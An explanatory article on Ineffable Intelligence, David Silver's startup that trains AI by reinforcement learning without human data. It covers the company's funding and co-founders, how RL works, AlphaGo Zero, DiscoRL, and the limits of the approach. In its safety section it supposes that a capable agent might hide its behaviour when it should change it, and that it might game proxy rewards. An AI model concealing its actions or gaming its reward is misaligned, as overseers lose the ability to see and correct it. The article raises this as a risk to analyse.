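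Flying Fish Partners, a Seattle venture firm that manages less than $250 million, made the first investment in Ineffable. GeekWire reports that it invested about four months before the company's public launch in April. Flying Fish had met many former DeepMind researchers through an earlier investment and hosted regular dinners for them in London. Heather Gorham, who worked at Flying Fish, approached Silver after he published an essay on learning from experience. Kahn dates her approach to early 2024, but the essay came out in 2025, so either that date or the order of events must be wrong.

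Sequoia and Lightspeed then led the $1.1 billion round that valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google, two British public investors and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, among the other backers. It also mentions unnamed "strategic angels", who could include Hassabis. Silver, unlike his investors and employees, has pledged to give away everything he makes from his Ineffable shares, so he has less to gain personally than most founders from exaggerating the company's prospects.

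The six recruits whom Ineffable made co-founders in September have these roles:

| Person | Earlier work | Role at Ineffable |
|---|---|---|
| Junhyuk Oh | Led reinforcement learning on DeepMind's AlphaStar | Reinforcement learning |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | Studied how groups of AI agents compete and cooperate at DeepMind | Science team |
| Lasse Espeholt | Helped build Google's MetNet weather models | Computing and engineering strategy |
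| Chris Apps | Managed large research projects at DeepMind | "Mission acceleration" |
| Alexandre Laterre | Head of research at the AI company InstaDeep | Research engineering |
| Heather Gorham | Partner at Flying Fish | Computing, fundraising and operations |

Apps, Czarnecki and Oh had all worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* argued that Silver was rebuilding a team from before DeepMind reorganised around Gemini. It also pointed out that a founder's title helps attract researchers and costs less than cash.

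### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives. The environment can be almost anything the agent can affect, such as an RNA molecule in *Solving the RNA design problem with reinforcement learning*.

The board game Go is easier to picture. Players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 intersections and try to surround each other's stones, as Hurley (2025), in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, explains. For an agent learning Go, the main terms mean:

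- State: the current arrangement of stones
- Action: the agent's next move
- Reward: a number that measures success, such as 1 for winning the game and 0 for every other move
- Policy: the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state

The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward on average. Because most moves in Go earn nothing immediately, it also has to take account of later rewards. The discounted return adds these up, giving less weight to more distant ones:

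return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and the discount γ is usually between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth move adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there. Its first estimates are guesses. A standard method called temporal-difference learning improves each estimate by comparing it with the estimate for the next state:

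new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × next value − old value)

Suppose the agent values a position at 0.5. It makes a move that earns no immediate reward and reaches a position that it values at 1. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first position's new value is:

0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5) = 0.54

The move led to a better position than the agent expected, so the agent raises its estimate for the first position. The increase is small because one good result might be a fluke. After ten such updates the estimate would be about 0.76, and it would eventually approach 0.9.

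Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads backwards from the final moves to the early ones. The agent increasingly chooses moves that lead to high values. It must also try some moves that look worse to find out which of its estimates are wrong.

Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for a computer to store a value for each. Modern systems therefore use a neural network, which can estimate the value of positions it has never seen. Training the network takes an enormous amount of trial and error. *SwarmRL*, a paper on using the method in physics, describes it as data-inefficient and best suited to problems with plentiful data and few possible actions.

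### Silver's argument against human data

Language models first learn to predict the next word in huge collections of human text. Developers then train them further, partly with reinforcement learning, and often use people's opinions of the answers as the reward. Silver thinks both stages tie the models to what people already know.

He and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this argument in the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They wrote that "knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit", since developers have already used most of the best text. An agent that learns from experience does not run out of data, because it produces more each time it acts, and this data can become more advanced as the agent improves. In Go, for instance, an agent that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

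Silver also worries that human judges may reject ideas they do not understand. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Expert commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Kahn explains that if people had been rating each move during training, they might have taught the program not to play it.

This is a good argument against relying on human ratings, but it does not rule out starting with human text. A language model can also learn from results that nobody has to judge, such as whether a program runs correctly. It would then be rewarded for a strange idea that worked, just as AlphaGo was.

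Ineffable's plan excludes human data more strictly than the argument in Silver and Sutton's essay requires. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia's Huang and Lin describe a system with "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". They expect it to start with basic motor skills and eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics. The essay's main example of learning from experience was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million of its own.

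Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues at EQT Ventures, another investor in Ineffable, defend the stricter plan in *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence* by comparing it with evolution. They point out that evolution produced human intelligence without an earlier intelligence to copy. This shows that such learning is possible, but evolution took billions of years and happened across the whole planet. Ineffable would have to do it far more efficiently.

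### What DeepMind's game-playing programs showed

Silver's best evidence comes from Go. The original AlphaGo learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself.

Huang and Lin report that removing human games raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a gap of 1,300 points means the weaker player should win about one game in 1,800.

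However, DeepMind made other improvements to the program at the same time. In its 2017 paper, DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Master, a version with the newer design that still began with human games. Master's rating was 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, so most of the gain came before DeepMind removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero, which never saw human games, still beat Master by 89 games to 11, so human examples were unnecessary for reaching a higher level in Go.

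DeepMind extended the method to other games. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess and shogi as well as Go, and MuZero learned such games without being told the rules. StarCraft II is harder to learn from scratch because players choose from a huge range of actions and cannot see everything their opponent does, so DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games. This makes AlphaStar a less helpful example for Silver, who worked on it with three of Ineffable's new co-founders.

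### DiscoRL, a learning rule found by machine

People invented temporal-difference learning and the other standard rules for updating an agent, and Silver has spent years trying to automate that work too. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), which Czarnecki and Silver co-authored, describes a program trained to find its own update rule in very simple environments. The rule included the program's own substitute for value estimates, and it also worked reasonably well on Atari video games.

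A much larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in the journal *Nature* in October 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual update formula with a neural network, the "meta-network", which tells agents how to learn. It started out random and therefore useless. The researchers then improved it by repeating three steps:

1. Many agents played different games, all using the same meta-network to learn.
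2. The researchers measured how well the agents performed.
3. They adjusted the meta-network in the direction that would have made the agents perform better.

The researchers developed their first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It beat every existing rule on the Atari benchmark, according to The Next Web, but its results on unfamiliar games are more informative because it was developed on the Atari ones. They tested it without further adjustment on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added these games to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban.

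Across these tests, DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods. The rules worked in games with very different images and controls, and improved as the researchers added more varied games. This is good evidence that a machine can discover a general learning rule that rivals those designed by experts.

However, training Disco57 took about 600 million steps of experience per game, or 34.2 billion in all, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows DiscoRL's procedure. At 15 steps a second, a common rate for Atari experiments, that is about 72 years of continuous play. Computers can run many old video games at once and much faster than normal, but they cannot speed up a chemistry experiment in the same way.

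DiscoRL learned for itself how to learn from points scored in games. People designed the games and decided what would earn points, so it also does not show that an agent can do without human guidance altogether.

Oh and Silver, two of the people who know DiscoRL best, now work at Ineffable. Others can use the method too, because Google DeepMind published the code and the finished Disco103 rule under an open-source licence. Sutton has also become a possible competitor, since he started his own reinforcement learning laboratory after leaving the AI company Keen in July 2026.

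### The objection that most tasks are not games

Games have fixed rules and a score, but The Next Web argues that nobody has shown reinforcement learning to work on tasks with open-ended goals and ambiguous rewards, which include most useful tasks. Doolpa's *AlphaGo Architect David Silver Raises $1.1B for Ineffable Intelligence* (2026) reports that programmers made the same objection on the discussion site Hacker News when the company launched.

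Some useful tasks can be turned into games. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* did this with the search for quicker ways to multiply grids of numbers, a calculation that AI systems perform constantly. The game was played on a block of numbers, and each move subtracted a simple pattern from it. The agent lost one point per move and tried to reduce the block to zero. Any sequence of moves that reached zero was guaranteed to give a correct multiplication method, and shorter sequences gave methods that needed fewer multiplications.

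*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* describes similar work with computer code, in which an agent built a program one instruction at a time and earned reward for sorting test lists correctly and quickly. *SwarmRL* notes that other researchers have used reinforcement learning to control the hot plasma in experimental fusion reactors.

So the method also works outside games. It works best when a computer can measure success quickly and cheaply, as it can in both of these examples. A computer can't do that for teaching a child or negotiating a treaty, because people disagree about what counts as success. Drug design has a clear goal, but a drug company may wait years to find out whether a medicine works.

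Silver and Sutton's essay offers a partial answer by proposing that rewards come from real-world measurements, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. A person could set a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and the system would work out which measurements to combine. It would then adjust the combination based on whether the person was satisfied.

This would greatly widen the range of tasks, but the measurements are only substitutes for what people want. A school can raise exam results by teaching students to pass exams, or by discouraging weak students from sitting them. The user's feedback might correct such mistakes, but it would also bring back human judgement, which Silver sees as a limit on AI.

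GeekWire reports that Ineffable plans to train agents mainly in simulations, where they can pursue goals and work with one another. Simulations can run faster than the real world, but someone has to build them. Huang and Lin hope for a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. But an agent in a simulation can discover only the laws its programmers put there, along with any errors they made. It could still find surprising consequences of those laws, which would be valuable in engineering. To discover new physics, it would need data from real experiments.

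Simulating people may be even harder. *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay responding to Silver and Sutton, names "other minds" as a difficulty for their proposal. Agents that learn only from each other might develop a language, but they would have no reason to develop English or to care about what people discuss in it. Ineffable's system would have to learn about people before it could help them, and human data is the obvious source.

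### What recent mathematical proofs suggest

Mathematics is one of the best places to test Silver's claim, because a computer can check a formal proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned to prove competition problems using such checks. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* gives unproved theorems as an example of the knowledge that the startup might produce.

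Language models have already produced some new results. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version, as *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes. The models behind such results learned first from human text and then through reinforcement learning.

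This supports Silver's view that reinforcement learning can take AI beyond existing human knowledge, but it is evidence against his view of human data. If learning from human text set a firm ceiling, these models should not have been able to prove theorems that no one had proved. Their proofs also make it harder to defend what Frank Chang of Flying Fish told GeekWire in April, that language models, though powerful, cannot reach superintelligence.

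Silver could answer with the example of Go. AlphaGo also surpassed human players after learning from their games, but AlphaGo Zero later surpassed AlphaGo without using human games. A mathematical system that learned without human data might likewise find ideas that today's models miss because they learned to think like human mathematicians.

The comparison has an important weakness. The rules of Go are all an agent needs to start playing and to determine whether it has won. An agent can use the rules of logic to check whether a proof is valid, but not to work out which theorems are interesting. Without human mathematics, it could spend years proving true but pointless statements. Language models have already learned from human text which problems matter and which methods have worked before. Current evidence favours combining human data with reinforcement learning, at least for problems that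 people already care about.

Some of Silver's former colleagues seem to have reached the same conclusion. Kahn reports that the founders of Reflection AI had worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, yet they chose to build a language model, Beam.

### Safety

Ineffable's backers have said much more about what its system might discover than about how the company would control it. Huang and Lin, Sriramagiri and colleagues, and Sovereign AI all explained their investments without mentioning safety. Doolpa reports that the company describes superintelligence as beneficial on its website and expects it "within years, not decades", but neither statement is a plan for making it safe.

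In their essay, Silver and Sutton acknowledged that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems less dependent on human data might be harder to understand. They also saw some advantages. An agent that keeps learning could notice that people were unhappy with its behaviour and change it, and the time needed for real-world experiments could limit how quickly AI improves itself.

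The first of these advantages depends on the reward. An agent will respond to people's unhappiness only if its reward falls when they are unhappy, and a capable agent might find it easier to hide what it is doing than to stop. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) warns generally about badly specified goals. The title refers to the Greek myth in which King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and got exactly what he asked for. The problem is especially relevant to a system that chooses its own methods and learns about human values only through its reward, though Walsh was not writing about Ineffable.

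Such a system could also be difficult to inspect. A language model often writes out its reasoning in words that people can read, though these do not always accurately describe how it reached its answer. Ineffable's system would learn from experience "quite distinct from human language", according to NVIDIA, which is working with the company on its training hardware. Huang and Lin look forward to "non-human strategies for reasoning", which could make the system more inventive but harder to check.

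Training in simulations offers some protection, because an agent that behaves badly there harms nobody. That protection ends when people start using the agent in the real world, where it may behave badly even if it behaved well in the simulation.

### What results would count

Ineffable does not appear to have published any research results as of early December 2026. This is little evidence of whether its approach works, since the company raised most of its money only in April and completed its leadership team in September. Doolpa reports that it has not published a research timetable either, and Huang and Lin concede that the timeline to superintelligence is uncertain.

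Ineffable's work with Nvidia suggests that it is still building its basic infrastructure. A language model's developers can collect text before training begins, but a reinforcement learning system generates its data during training, so the simulations and the training must run at the same time. Engineers from both companies are designing a way to do this on a very large scale. Nvidia also says the system may need new kinds of models and new training algorithms.

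A good early sign would be a single agent that learned in one set of simulations and then quickly mastered very different ones, including some where the goal was not a score. Another Atari record would add little, because DiscoRL has already shown that the team's methods work there.

The most informative experiment would repeat the comparison between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero outside games. Ineffable could train two systems with the same design and computing power, one starting from human text and the other from nothing, and have both work on unsolved problems in mathematics. If the second system eventually overtook the first, Silver would have strong evidence that human data limits AI. If it stayed far behind as computing power increased, the case for Ineffable's strict approach would be much weaker.

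The company might also start using human data. That could make business sense, and Silver's team might do very well. But Ineffable would then compete directly with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which already combine human text with reinforcement learning and have far more money to spend on it.
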